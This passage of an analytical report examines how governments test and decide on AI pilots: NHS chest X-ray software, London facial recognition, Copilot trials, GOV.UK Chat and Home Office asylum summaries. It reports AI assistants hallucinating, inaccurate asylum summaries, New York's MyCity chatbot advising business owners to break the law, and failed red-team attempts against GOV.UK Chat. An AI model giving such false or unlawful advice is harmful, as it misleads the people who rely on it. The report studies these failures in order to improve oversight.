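In the first four months, property crime was 35% lower in the two busier districts than in their control districts, a statistically significant difference. A police force could have used that figure to promote the software. RAND reported it but did not treat it as the trial's result, because the improvement did not last and nobody could separate the effect of the maps from the effect of the extra work. The justice department's summary, *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014), also concluded that it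 was unclear whether predictive maps were more useful than ordinary ones.

The main test could show that the software was ineffective, but not that it was harmful. Officers in the highlighted areas stopped people who seemed suspicious or were breaking minor rules. The experiment's plan listed more of these stops, called field interviews, as a desired outcome, along with more arrests for serious offences. Stopping an innocent person because of a wrong prediction would therefore have counted as progress. Amsterdam's pilot had no control group, but it had a better safety measure because it treated needless investigations as the harm to be reduced.

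### Why health registers its trials

Medical researchers have strong reasons to publish their tests in advance. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a new clinical trial unless the researchers registered it by the time they enrolled the first patient. Researchers also need approval from an ethics committee before they can experiment on patients.

When a ministry doesn't fix its tests in advance, the reasons are largely institutional. It can call new staff software a service improvement, which doesn't usually need an ethics committee's approval, and it can publish the evaluation on its own website even if nobody registered it. Officials may also see a fixed public test as a political risk, since an opponent can quote the target if the tool misses it. Counting wrongly flagged welfare applicants is no harder than counting interval cancers, and the results arrive much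 sooner.

Health studies do not always meet the field's own standard. Imperial College London ran another British study of AI in breast screening, starting in 2021, with public research funding. The ISRCTN register includes the study's results, but the box for registration in advance is blank.

A register's requirements matter more than its existence. EDITH's entry gives the measures, the group sizes and the limits that AI must meet. Amsterdam listed Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register before the pilot had results. That entry, *Researchworthiness*, contains no threshold for success and describes the model as better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. The city has since marked the algorithm as out of use, with an end date of September 2023, but has not removed the claim or added the pilot's results.

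Outsiders can use Britain's Evaluation Registry to notice when a report is missing, but not when a measure of success has changed. Adding two compulsory fields, one for the primary outcome and one for the result that would stop the project, would bring the registry much closer to what medical researchers already do. Departments could still keep the rest of a sensitive plan private.

### Software that changes during the trial

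The objection that AI changes too quickly for fixed plans is strongest against slow trials. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final result in January 2026. A hospital buying the software now might get a version that the trial didn't test. Waiting to count interval cancers after every update would make it impossible to improve the software.

Amsterdam's developers changed their model between tests but kept the same measure of bias, which is how they discovered that the adjustment had worked on old applications and failed on new ones. If they had changed the measure along with the model, they might have mistaken the new bias for an improvement.

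EDITH suggests a way to combine a slow trial with quicker checks. Towards the end, the researchers will run the competing AI tools on mammograms already collected in the trial and compare the tools' accuracy. Such a test doesn't affect anyone's care, and researchers could repeat it when a supplier releases a new version. It can't show how radiologists would respond to the new version's advice, so a large change might still need another live trial. The organisers could decide in advance how large a change would require one. Some medical trials already use adaptive designs, which allow changes partway through under rules set at the start.

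Sanders thought that text from social workers' reports was a poor basis for prediction, partly because staff leave and councils adopt new ways of working. Such changes could make a model less accurate even if its code stayed the same, and detecting this would require continuing to count its errors after the trial.

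## Whether unfavourable evidence changed the decision

Amsterdam ended Smart Check after a disappointing pilot. In England, the health service helped to pay for a much stronger test of software that reads chest X-rays. The result, in March 2026, was also disappointing, but eleven weeks later the government announced that every NHS trust in England would get this kind of software. Independent researchers could confirm fewer than a fifth of the matches made by the London police's live facial recognition. Six months later, the police moved it from trials to regular use.

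### The X-ray fund and NICE's verdict

When a GP suspects lung cancer, the first test is usually a chest X-ray. A radiologist or specially trained radiographer reads it, and a suspicious X-ray should lead quickly to a CT scan, which shows much more detail. AI software can prioritise suspicious X-rays by moving them to the front of the queue, or act as a second reader by marking suspicious areas for the human reader to consider. Many products do both.

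The health secretary, Steve Barclay, announced £21 million for AI on 23 June 2023 in an article for Digital Health News, *Health Secretary* (2023). NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund* gives the purpose as speeding up deployment of "the most promising" tools. The money went to 12 regional imaging networks covering about half of England's acute hospital trusts.

Three months later, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and technologies, published its assessment, *Artificial intelligence-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023). NICE said there was not enough evidence to recommend the software for patients referred by GPs, and that hospitals should use it only in research.

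According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, reviewers found no relevant evidence for ten of the 14 products. They also found no study of how accurately clinicians using the software read GP patients' X-rays. Studies of hospital patients were a poor substitute, because those patients are more likely to have cancer, often at a later stage when it is easier to see. NICE's *Recommendations* warned that the software could lead to missed cancers or unnecessary CT scans. Hospitals already using it could continue, but only under an evaluation framework and with a clinician reviewing every X-ray.

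The fund was hard to reconcile with NICE's guidance, even with evaluations planned, because it aimed to speed up deployment of the software in half the country's trusts. NICE's committee had considered letting hospitals adopt it while they collected evidence, but restricted the software to research because the committee could not tell whether the benefits would outweigh the risks. One could still see the fund as the research that NICE wanted, because NHS England planned the evaluations to fill the gaps that NICE had identified.

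### Late software and late findings

The programme fell behind schedule almost immediately. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed the fund's 66 trusts, out of England's 124 acute trusts. Officials had expected contracts by November 2023 and first use in December. In the three networks the researchers studied most closely, managers signed contracts between March and September 2024. Only 24 trusts were using the tools by November 2024, and 43 by June 2025.

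The causes were mostly ordinary. Hospital staff were busy, computer systems differed, and losing bidders complained or brought legal challenges. Some members of the panels choosing the software doubted they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart.

The evaluators had planned to study staff experience of the tools in a first phase, which ended in November 2024, but because of these delays too few hospitals had started using them. Their report on that phase, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), therefore concentrates on buying and preparing the software. NHS England did require trusts to submit figures before and after deployment, on a template it called "benefits metrics". Eight of the 11 networks in the study had sent baseline figures.

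Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the evaluators, reported findings on effects and costs on 16 March 2026. Where the evaluators could measure it, the software had prioritised about 90% of the X-rays that were highly suspicious for cancer. Staff liked the tools and valued the reassurance of a second check. Costs were lower than in the period just before deployment, although some records of the cost of introducing the software were missing. The gain in patients' health was consistent but negligible.

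After the software arrived, the number of people who went on to further tests rose in some trusts and fell in others, without a clear reason. Many trusts were poorly equipped to monitor the software's effects, and Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the evaluators, was surprised that their ability to do so had apparently played no part in deciding which sites got funding. A trust that can't link its X-rays to later diagnoses can't count the cancers it missed, so part of the programme could not detect the harm NICE had warned about.

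A tool that saves a little money and does no harm may still be worth having, and Nuffield Trust's *Infographic* (2026), the evaluators' summary, described AI as showing promise for wider use. But it also called for a better understanding of how the tools affect patients. A comparison with the previous months also can't separate the software's effects from those of new staff or a shorter waiting list.

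### What the LungIMPACT trial found

A randomised trial could separate them, and NICE had named one, LungIMPACT, as a possible source of the missing evidence. The researchers registered it on 21 March 2023, three months before the fund's announcement. Its ISRCTN entry, *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time to...* (2023), lists two primary outcomes: the time from X-ray to CT scan and the time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis. The entry names NHS England as one of two funders.

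*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays taken at five trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. On randomly chosen days, the software alerted staff to suspicious X-rays so that they could read them immediately. On the other days, staff read the X-rays in the usual order. Staff saw the software's marks on each image in both groups, so the groups differed only in whether the software also changed the reading order.

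| Median time from X-ray | With prioritisation | Without prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To the written report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Patients got no measurable benefit from the 13 hours saved, because they then waited weeks for appointments and scans. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next", Woznitza said in a statement from University College London Hospitals (UCLH, 2026). National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 scans in the whole trial happened that quickly. In an earlier, much smaller study by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious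 ones for a scan the same day, which cut the time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

The trial does not rule out some benefit. Its 95% confidence interval for the time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer. The researchers had planned to detect a drop of ten days from 63, about 16%, which is just inside that range. The interval for CT scans is narrower, from 7% shorter to 2% longer.

The paper also has one figure that looks better for the software, as about 3.4% of patients had a CT scan within 14 days when it prioritised X-rays, compared with 3.0% when it didn't. On a simple calculation, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. But the researchers had not named this percentage as an outcome, and the extra early scans did not lead to a significantly earlier diagnosis. They concluded that hospitals using AI on X-rays ordered by GPs should leave out prioritisation, which adds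 cost and complexity.

### The decision to reach every trust

*Nature Medicine* published the trial on 24 March 2026, before the government announced its next decision, the national rollout, on 10 June.

| Date | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Researchers register LungIMPACT | |
| June 2023 | | Ministers announce the £21 million fund |
| September 2023 | NICE finds too little evidence for routine use | |
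| May 2024 | | The first trusts start using the tools |
| 16 March 2026 | Evaluators report lower costs and a negligible health gain | |
| 24 March 2026 | LungIMPACT shows no significant effect on time to diagnosis | |
| 19 May 2026 | A comparison of seven tools shows wide differences in accuracy | |
| 10 June 2026 | | Ministers promise £20 million to reach every trust by 2029 |

Ministers continued to promise faster diagnosis after the trial. On 29 April, Baroness Merron, a health minister, told Parliament that the fund was paying for tools "to enable faster diagnosis and treatment of lung cancer" (Merron, 2026, *Cancer*). The June announcement, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, called the software "proven technology" and mentioned neither LungIMPACT nor NICE. It presented the money as part of the Exemplars programme and relied on two figures.

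One claim was that more than four million patients had received a faster diagnosis or all-clear. Digital Health News' *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026) described the same four million more cautiously, as patients whose assessment the tools had supported. The figure measures how often hospitals used the software, but a control group would be needed to measure how many patients got a result sooner.

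The other figure was that radiologists now analysed scans in an average of four days, against eight days previously "for the most complex cases". It is unclear whether both numbers describe the same kind of case. Even if they do, this is a before-and-after comparison, and LungIMPACT had found that the step it measures made no significant difference to the rest of the patient's wait. Ian Murray, the digital government minister, nevertheless said that an answer in four days instead of eight meant "a much quicker path to treatment or reassurance". The claim about reassurance is fair, since a patient without cancer benefits from hearing sooner, but the claim about treatment conflicts with the best available evidence.

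Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026) reported in July that the tools supported one in three chest X-rays in England and were in everyday use at 64 trusts. By then, reversing the policy would have meant taking software away from staff who liked it.

### What is known about the second reader

If someone cites LungIMPACT against the rollout, the government can fairly reply that the trial tested only prioritisation, while the announcement described the tools mainly as a "second pair of eyes". Software that helps a radiologist notice a small tumour could save lives even if it never changed the order of the queue. Because every reader in the trial could see the software's marks, the trial can't show what would have happened without them.

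The trial does contain some evidence on missed cancers. Doctors eventually diagnosed lung cancer in 558 patients, and Woznitza and colleagues looked back at how the software and the human reader had classified each patient's X-ray.

| | Reader's report abnormal | Reader's report normal |
|---|---|---|
| Software found something abnormal | 450 | 53 |
| Software found nothing abnormal | 22 | 33 |

The 53 patients whom only the software had flagged waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients in whom both the software and the readers had found something. If readers had acted on the software's flags, some patients might have started treatment months earlier. This is the trial's most promising result for the second reader.

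But in those 53 cases the software was already acting as a second reader, and the human reader still reported the X-ray as normal with the software's marks available. Some of the flags may have been for something other than cancer, such as an enlarged heart, because the researchers counted any abnormality. They knew of only a few cases where the human reader had definitely made a mistake. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and they want a detailed study of the cases.

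Acting on every flag would take a lot of work, because the software and the written report disagreed on 30% of X-rays. Specialists reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found that 21,511 (81%) needed no action. So many false alarms could lead readers to ignore the software. NICE's committee also worried that a "normal" label could make readers look less carefully. The 33 cancers missed by both the software and the report don't show whether that happened, since some tumours don't appear on an X-ray.

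The choice of product matters too. Ahmed Maiter and colleagues ran seven commercial tools on X-rays from 5,235 GP patients at one British centre. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* reports that the best tool detected 77.8% of the visible lung cancers and the worst 20.8%, or about 56 and 15 of roughly 72 cancers. Three tools found more tumours than the radiologists' reports, and four fewer. The number of extra false alarms ranged from 10 to 2,039.

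Those results appeared on 19 May, three weeks before the rollout announcement, according to AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection*. One of the seven tools was qXR, the product used in LungIMPACT, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection* (2026). The researchers tested the tools without radiologists, so a good radiologist might make up for a weak tool. Still, the variation between tools makes it hard to call AI for chest X-rays a single proven technology. The networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied had bought from only two of the 16 suppliers that bid, so the accuracy of those two products matters most for the rollout.

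More favourable evidence came after the decision. Cipriano (2026), in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection*, reported that researchers in several countries had used AI on nearly 500,000 routine X-rays and identified 209 previously undiagnosed lung cancers. That is about one for every 2,400 X-rays, which would be worthwhile if there were few false alarms. The finding supports the idea of a second reader, but ministers could not have relied on it in June.

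The evidence lacks a trial that compares how many cancers are missed by readers with the software and readers without it. If 58 acute trusts are still waiting for the tools and will get them over three years, the government could use the rollout as a trial by choosing the order at random and comparing the early trusts with the late ones. The announcement included no such plan. It did include £8.1 million to study six other technologies, with a promise to expand those that prove effective, "following the same path as the AI X-ray tools".

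### London's facial recognition trials

Live facial recognition raises the same problem with a different kind of error. Police point cameras at a street, and software compares each passing face with a watchlist of people they want to find. If the similarity is above a set threshold, the software alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person. A false match can lead police to question or detain someone who has done nothing wrong.

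The Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live facial recognition, from the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016 to February 2019. The trials were also real operations in which officers stopped and arrested people. The force allowed Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex to observe the last six, and their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* came out in July 2019.

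Fussey and Murray analysed 42 matches. Officers judged 16 not credible and took no action. They lost four people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 turned out not to be the person on the watchlist. The researchers could therefore confirm eight of the 42 matches (19%) as correct. Human checks had removed many false matches, but officers still stopped more wrong people than right ones.

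Fussey and Murray also criticised the design of the trials, because the police had concentrated on whether the technology worked and had not set out clearly how they would judge its value to policing. The researchers thought a court might well find the deployments unlawful, because no law explicitly authorised them.

The force replied that it was extremely disappointed by the report's "negative and unbalanced tone". It defended the legal basis of the trials and put the software's error rate at about one in 1,000. Both sides could be right about the errors, because they used different denominators. The police divided false alerts by all the faces the cameras scanned, while Fussey and Murray counted correct matches as a share of all matches.

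In a deployment at Oxford Circus on 27 February 2020, the cameras scanned about 8,600 faces and produced eight alerts, seven of them false. The police measure divides false alerts by faces scanned, which gives an error rate of about one in 1,200 and shows how likely a passer-by is to trigger a false alert. The researchers' measure divides false alerts by all alerts, which gives seven in eight and shows how far an officer can trust an alert. A safety report should include both figures, and a plan fixed before the trials could have required them.

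### From trial to regular use

The Metropolitan Police announced on 24 January 2020 that it would start using live facial recognition in regular operations. It told the public that the trials had shown the system would identify 70% of wanted people who walked past and give a false alert for one person in 1,000. The independent report had been public for six months by then, and the force knew about its criticisms but disagreed with them.

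In the meantime, the police had gained some support from a September 2019 High Court ruling that South Wales Police's use of similar technology was lawful. The Metropolitan Police also published its legal reasoning and deployment rules, which answered part of the complaint about transparency. In August 2020, however, the Court of Appeal reversed the South Wales ruling. It held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. The judgment led to tighter rules but did not end the use of the technology.

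Better evidence on accuracy came three years after the decision. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software for the two forces with volunteers who walked past the cameras. At the recommended setting, the software found 89% of the people on the watchlist. With 10,000 faces on that list, it wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that setting, but at lower settings the software wrongly matched black people more often.

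In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces on the street and made 962 arrests. Ten of about 2,000 alerts were false, or about one in 200, whereas earlier most had been false. The 2020 decision now looks much easier to defend on accuracy than it did at the time.

Eight of the ten false alerts concerned black people, which raises a question about fairness. Chance alone would produce at least eight out of ten about one time in 2,400 if a quarter of the people passing the cameras were black, and about one time in 18 if half were. Nobody can calculate the false alert rate for each group without knowing how many people from each group passed the cameras.

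Policy followed a similar order to 2020. In August 2025 the government announced ten new facial recognition vans for seven forces outside London. In December it opened a consultation on a new legal framework for the technology. In January 2026 it announced plans to increase the number of vans to 50, so ministers had already decided to expand the technology's use while respondents to the consultation could still influence the rules.

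### Commitment before evidence

In neither case had anyone agreed in advance what would follow from a bad result. LungIMPACT had a registered plan, two primary outcomes and enough patients for a serious test, but NHS England had not said what it would do if prioritisation failed. Ministers could therefore defend the software as a second reader, a use nobody had tested in the same way. The police could likewise choose the denominator that made their results look better. Both replies had some merit, which is why a department needs to decide before the results arrive how it will measure success and what it will do if the pilot fails.

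A stopping rule for the X-ray software could have tied funding for prioritisation to faster diagnosis, and funding for the second reader to a separate count of missed cancers. After March 2026 the government could then have dropped prioritisation and kept testing the second reader, without ending the whole programme. It could still do so, because most of the rollout has yet to happen.

The power to stop a pilot was just as weak. NICE was independent and reached an unfavourable conclusion, but hospitals only have to take its guidance into account, not necessarily follow it. Fussey and Murray could only publish their findings. The Court of Appeal could bind a police force, but it ruled on the law, not on whether the cameras had passed a test.

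Two cases can't show how often governments ignore bad results. Both are prominent British programmes with strong political support, and both are known partly because critics could cite an unfavourable report. A pilot that officials quietly dropped after poor findings would attract much less attention. The public record also doesn't show what ministers and police commanders discussed in private. They may have read the evidence carefully and judged that the benefits still justified going ahead. In London, later accuracy figures partly support that judgement.

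## What trials of government AI assistants measured

The X-ray and facial recognition trials at least produced error counts that people could debate. Trials of AI assistants for office work have mostly measured time saved instead. These assistants draft emails, summarise documents and answer questions. They run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models sometimes present invented facts as true, an error known as hallucination.

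The largest British trial tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. From 30 September to 31 December 2024, the Government Digital Service (GDS) gave it to 20,000 staff in 12 public organisations. According to GDS's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the staff saved an average of 26 minutes a day.

### How the trial arrived at 26 minutes

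Towards the end of the trial, GDS asked users in a survey how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, but nobody timed the work. Users chose from bands that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and GDS used the middle of each band, so a band of 10 to 20 minutes, for example, would count as 15. GDS counted the top band as 60 minutes, which if anything understates the savings reported by the users who chose it. It then multiplied the average over a working year to get 13 days.

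One weakness of this method is that it relies on self-report. Users have to guess how long a task would have taken without Copilot, and those who enjoy using it may overestimate the time it saved. People may also forget the time they spent correcting drafts or working on ones they abandoned.

The second is self-selection, which occurs when people who choose to be in a sample differ from those who don't. GDS received 7,115 responses from the 20,000 users, a rate of about 36%. Only 2% of respondents said they had never used Copilot, but Microsoft's usage data showed that about 20% of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous month. These measures aren't identical, but the gap suggests that keen users were more likely to respond. If everyone who didn't respond had saved nothing, the average would fall to about nine minutes. If respondents' guesses were right, the true figure is probably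 between that and the reported average.

GDS acknowledged that the time savings were self-reported and that it could not tell how staff had used the time. These caveats were not widely repeated. Microsoft published the result with an endorsement from Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and described the saving as nearly two weeks a year for each person.

The report contains no count of errors. Some users worried about incorrect information, and a human resources employee said that mistakes in grievance cases could damage reputations. GDS concluded that Copilot needed human oversight "at all times". But GDS did not check a sample of Copilot's work, so a reader can't tell whether one summary in ten or one in 10,000 contained a serious mistake.

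### The same product in one department

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) had 1,000 of the licences. Its pilot was part of the cross-government trial (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). DBT also ran its own smaller evaluation, in which it asked harder questions.

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) gave about 70% of its M365 Copilot licences to volunteers and the rest to people chosen at random. It asked all licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November 2024, recording each task and how long it took. According to DBT's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 people returned usable diaries, 82% of them volunteers. On those figures, about 35% of volunteers did so, compared with only 18% of the people chosen at random. DBT found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups. This is reassuring,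 but DBT could compare only people who had filled in a diary.

DBT also subtracted the time staff spent on output they didn't use and on tasks they did only because they had Copilot. This made a large difference for some tasks. Staff saved an average of 1.3 hours when drafting documents but nothing on presentations, and they lost about 36 minutes each time they used Copilot for scheduling. Respondents to the cross-government survey had reported saving 19 minutes on presentations and 9 minutes on scheduling. DBT had data on only 14 scheduling tasks, and it warned against comparing departments that used different methods. Still, a survey that leaves out discarded work will tend to overstate the benefit.

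DBT found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement either. This doesn't show that productivity stayed the same, because measuring it was not one of DBT's main aims and DBT collected little data on it.

In the smallest but most informative part of the evaluation, a researcher watched eleven people do short exercises, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst then marked their work for accuracy out of five, without knowing who had used Copilot.

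| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Time with Copilot | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25 min | 21 min |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 1.5 | 5 | 11 min | 19 min |
| Summarising reports | 4 | 2.5 | 13 min | 42 min |
| Writing an email | 4.3 | 4 | 8 min | 8 min |

Each group had only two or three people, so one weak analyst could account for most of a difference, and DBT advised caution. But the exercise shows why it matters to measure accuracy and time together. In a survey about time alone, the people making slides would have reported saving nearly eight minutes, but their answers would not have shown that the slides were much less accurate. The exercise also shows why a trial should check the work of people without the tool. Copilot's summaries weren't perfect, but they scored higher than those staff wrote without it.

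DBT asked diary keepers directly whether they had noticed hallucinations, meaning false or misleading information presented as fact. Of the diary keepers, 22% (66 people) had, 43% had not, and most of the rest were unsure or didn't answer. This is more than the cross-government report provides, but it measures the share of people who noticed hallucinations, not the share of outputs that contained them. Those 66 people might have seen one each or dozens, and people who noticed none might have missed some.

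### What a control group would have added

GDS could have invited 40,000 volunteers and given Copilot to a random half, so that both groups were equally keen. The other half could have had it three months later. To test both productivity and errors, researchers could have compared how many cases or letters each group completed, and had experts mark a sample of each group's work without knowing who had used AI. DBT came close to a fair comparison when it gave out 300 licences at random, but it took no measurements beforehand and used its control group only for interviews and the observed exercises.

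The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which was also part of the cross-government trial, compared survey responses from 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 staff without licences, adjusting for differences in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. It acknowledges that users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, that there was no baseline, and that every measure was self-reported. It also reports that 85% of users rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting notes as good or very good, but doesn't compare any notes with what people had said.

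None of the three evaluations specifies a result that would have ended the purchase. DWP made a free version of Copilot available to all staff in April 2025, nine months before it published its findings, but the evaluation did not cover that version. DWP had also limited the trial to corporate staff, excluding jobcentres. Yet according to Microsoft's account of the trial, work coaches, who advise people looking for jobs, were using Copilot to personalise their advice. They may have been using the free version, in which case the evaluation did not cover the use most likely to affect the public.

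### The Humphrey tools that closed

While buying Copilot, the government was closing assistants it had built itself. The Incubator for AI (i.AI), a team in DSIT, had developed the Humphrey tools. In a letter dated 1 April, the minister, Ian Murray, said that the department had closed four of them: Redbox, Parlex, Caddy and Medguard (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data*, 2026).

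Murray wrote that the pilots had shown how AI could make work more efficient, but that several were "now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms". Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that he wanted staff to focus on areas such as social housing and education. These are reasonable grounds for closing a tool, but they aren't findings about safety. The evidence is also very uneven across the tools.

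**Redbox** helped civil servants summarise documents and prepare briefings. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) publicised Redbox's "promising early outcomes" in *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT* (Laing, 2024), a month before its trial of the tool began. The trial ended in March 2025. i.AI closed Redbox that December, according to DBT's *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, but DBT kept its own version and developed it into a tool called DBT Assist. DBT's evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), came out on 28 September 2026, 18 months after the trial ended. By then the department no longer existed under its old name.

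Medguard has the most useful published results. i.AI tested AI on real health service records to help pharmacists spot dangerous prescriptions. *Building better frontline services*, an archived i.AI page, reports that experts reviewed 277 cases. The AI detected every known prescribing problem but raised false alarms for 17% of patients. It found all the relevant issues and recommended the right action in only 46.9% of cases. Its reasoning about individual patients was more of a problem than its medical knowledge.

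i.AI published 45 detailed examples of where Medguard failed and why. If the trial had reported only problems detected, Medguard would have had a perfect score. The team says that poor data had already made the planned tool unworkable, so the results may not have caused the closure. They would still have been a good reason not to give Medguard to pharmacists, and it is misleading to describe the tool as "superseded".

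**Caddy** helps advisers at Citizens Advice, a charity, answer questions about benefits, debt and housing. Citizens Advice piloted it in six offices for four to six weeks, measuring accuracy as well as time saved, and a supervisor had to review every answer (Stanford Law School describes the design). In a randomised trial, Caddy halved the time taken to answer questions. About 80% of its answers were good enough to pass to advisers unchanged, and supervisors had to deal with the rest. Despite Murray's letter, the archived i.AI page still describes Caddy as live in more than 40 offices, with over 70 on a waiting list. Perhaps DSIT stopped developing it while Citizens Advice carried on using it.

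Parlex searched parliamentary debates, so a bad search might have embarrassed a minister but was unlikely to hurt anyone. i.AI does not appear to have published an evaluation of it, though *i.AI's approach to evaluation* links to an evaluation of Consult, a Humphrey tool that was kept.

### GOV.UK Chat's accuracy tests

The Government Digital Service (GDS) tested GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for the government's own website whose errors would reach the public directly, more carefully than the departments tested Copilot. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024) describes how colleagues tried to make the system misbehave, experts scored its answers, and about a dozen users tried it before GDS invited 1,000 more. GDS concluded that the answers were not yet accurate enough for GOV.UK, so it continued testing the chatbot instead of releasing it.

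*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes two later, larger pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app. Experts and automated tools scored the answers, and accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance, and many that failed were just incomplete.

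The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers were accurate, people asking 100 such questions would get about 79 accurate answers, nine inaccurate ones and 12 refusals. A refusal is usually safer than an inaccurate answer, because the person knows to look elsewhere.

GDS did not say how many of the inaccurate answers could have done harm. Leaving out the deadline for an appeal could make someone lose their benefits, which is much worse than leaving out a link to a form. GDS reviewed answers to 1,338 questions from the app, enough to learn something useful about how often dangerous mistakes occur. If it had found none, the 95% upper bound on their rate would have been about one in 450, by the rule of three.

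Its figures on deliberate misuse are more complete. Users made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful response, and all failed. Under the same rule, up to about one attempt in 170 might still succeed, or more if later attackers are cleverer. The survey of app users was much weaker, because the findings that 73% thought the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied appear to come from just 45 responses.

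GDS published no pass mark. It judged accuracy too low in 2024 and high enough in 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether 90% was the target or simply the score when GDS decided to go ahead. The Government of Canada (2025) reported that experts had checked its assistant's answers to 800 questions and found 95% accuracy in English and 94% in French, though the two governments may have marked answers differently. GDS said its chatbot scored higher than popular consumer assistants on questions about government, but it gave no figure for people who search GOV.UK themselves, some of whom also misread the rules.

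In January 2026, the Government Digital Service's (GDS) *Our roadmap for modern digital government* (2026) said that the findings justified a public release. GDS did not publish those findings until March, when it also confirmed that all users of the app would get the chatbot first and that tests on the wider website would begin later in 2026. GDS can replace the underlying model whenever a better one appears, so the 90% figure will soon be out of date unless GDS keeps publishing new scores.

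### AI summaries in asylum cases

The Home Office tested an assistant on much more serious decisions, those on asylum claims. An official interviews each claimant at length about why they fear returning home, and a caseworker later decides the claim. The assistant used a language model to summarise the interview transcripts. In its own evaluation, published in April 2025, the Home Office reported that the summaries saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case, and that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript.

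The Home Office removed the summaries known to be bad from the pilot. This protected the claimants, but it meant the pilot could not answer the main safety question, which is whether caseworkers would notice when a summary is wrong. The department relies on them to do so. Caseworkers who check a summary by reading the whole transcript will save little time, but if they skip that check, they may miss something the summary left out, such as a claimant's account of being tortured.

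The Home Office went ahead with the tool and, by October 2026, was using it in every asylum decision, along with another that searches information about countries, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, investigated for six months with help from two MPs. It reports that spot checks have found a higher error rate than the pilot did, and that claimants still aren't told when AI has summarised their case. Stopping rules are meant for cases where errors rise after deployment, but the tool remains in use.

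Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, or 30 out of every 10,000. A sample of 30 would probably reveal errors that occur in 9% of summaries, but if 1% of summaries omitted a vital part of someone's account, there would be a 74% chance that the sample included none of them. The number checked matters more than the share, so the Home Office could learn a good deal from a few hundred well-chosen cases.

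### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions, and called it a pilot. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a non-profit news site, found that it was advising people to break the law, for example by answering that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash. Ten members of The Markup's staff separately asked it whether landlords had to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All ten got the answer no, although city law requires landlords to accept them.

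Ten wrong answers to one question don't give an overall error rate, and the city does not appear to have published one. But a few city lawyers with a list of common questions could have found this fault in an afternoon. The city added stronger warnings that answers might be wrong. The mayor, Eric Adams, kept the chatbot online and argued that a pilot was the way to find and fix problems. His argument would have been more convincing if the city had set an accuracy level that the chatbot had to reach by a certain date.

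In January 2026 the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot unusable and said he would shut it down as he looked for savings in the city's budget. Its errors were part of the reason, but the city had kept it running for almost two years after they were discovered. The decision came after an election and did not depend on any test result specified in advance.

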